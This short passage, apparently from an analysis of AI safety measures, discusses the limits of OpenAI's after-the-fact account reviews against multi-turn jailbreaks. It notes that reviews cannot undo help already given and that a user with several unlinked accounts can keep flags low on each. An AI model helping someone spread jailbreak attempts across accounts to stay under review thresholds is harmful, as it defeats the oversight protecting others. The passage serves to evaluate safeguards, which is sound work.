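Account reviews also have limits that better classifiers won't remove. A review that begins after the conversation can't undo the help the user already got, and someone with several unlinked accounts can keep the number of flags on each one low. OpenAI describes its review process but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many multi-turn jailbreaks the reviews catch that the classifiers miss.
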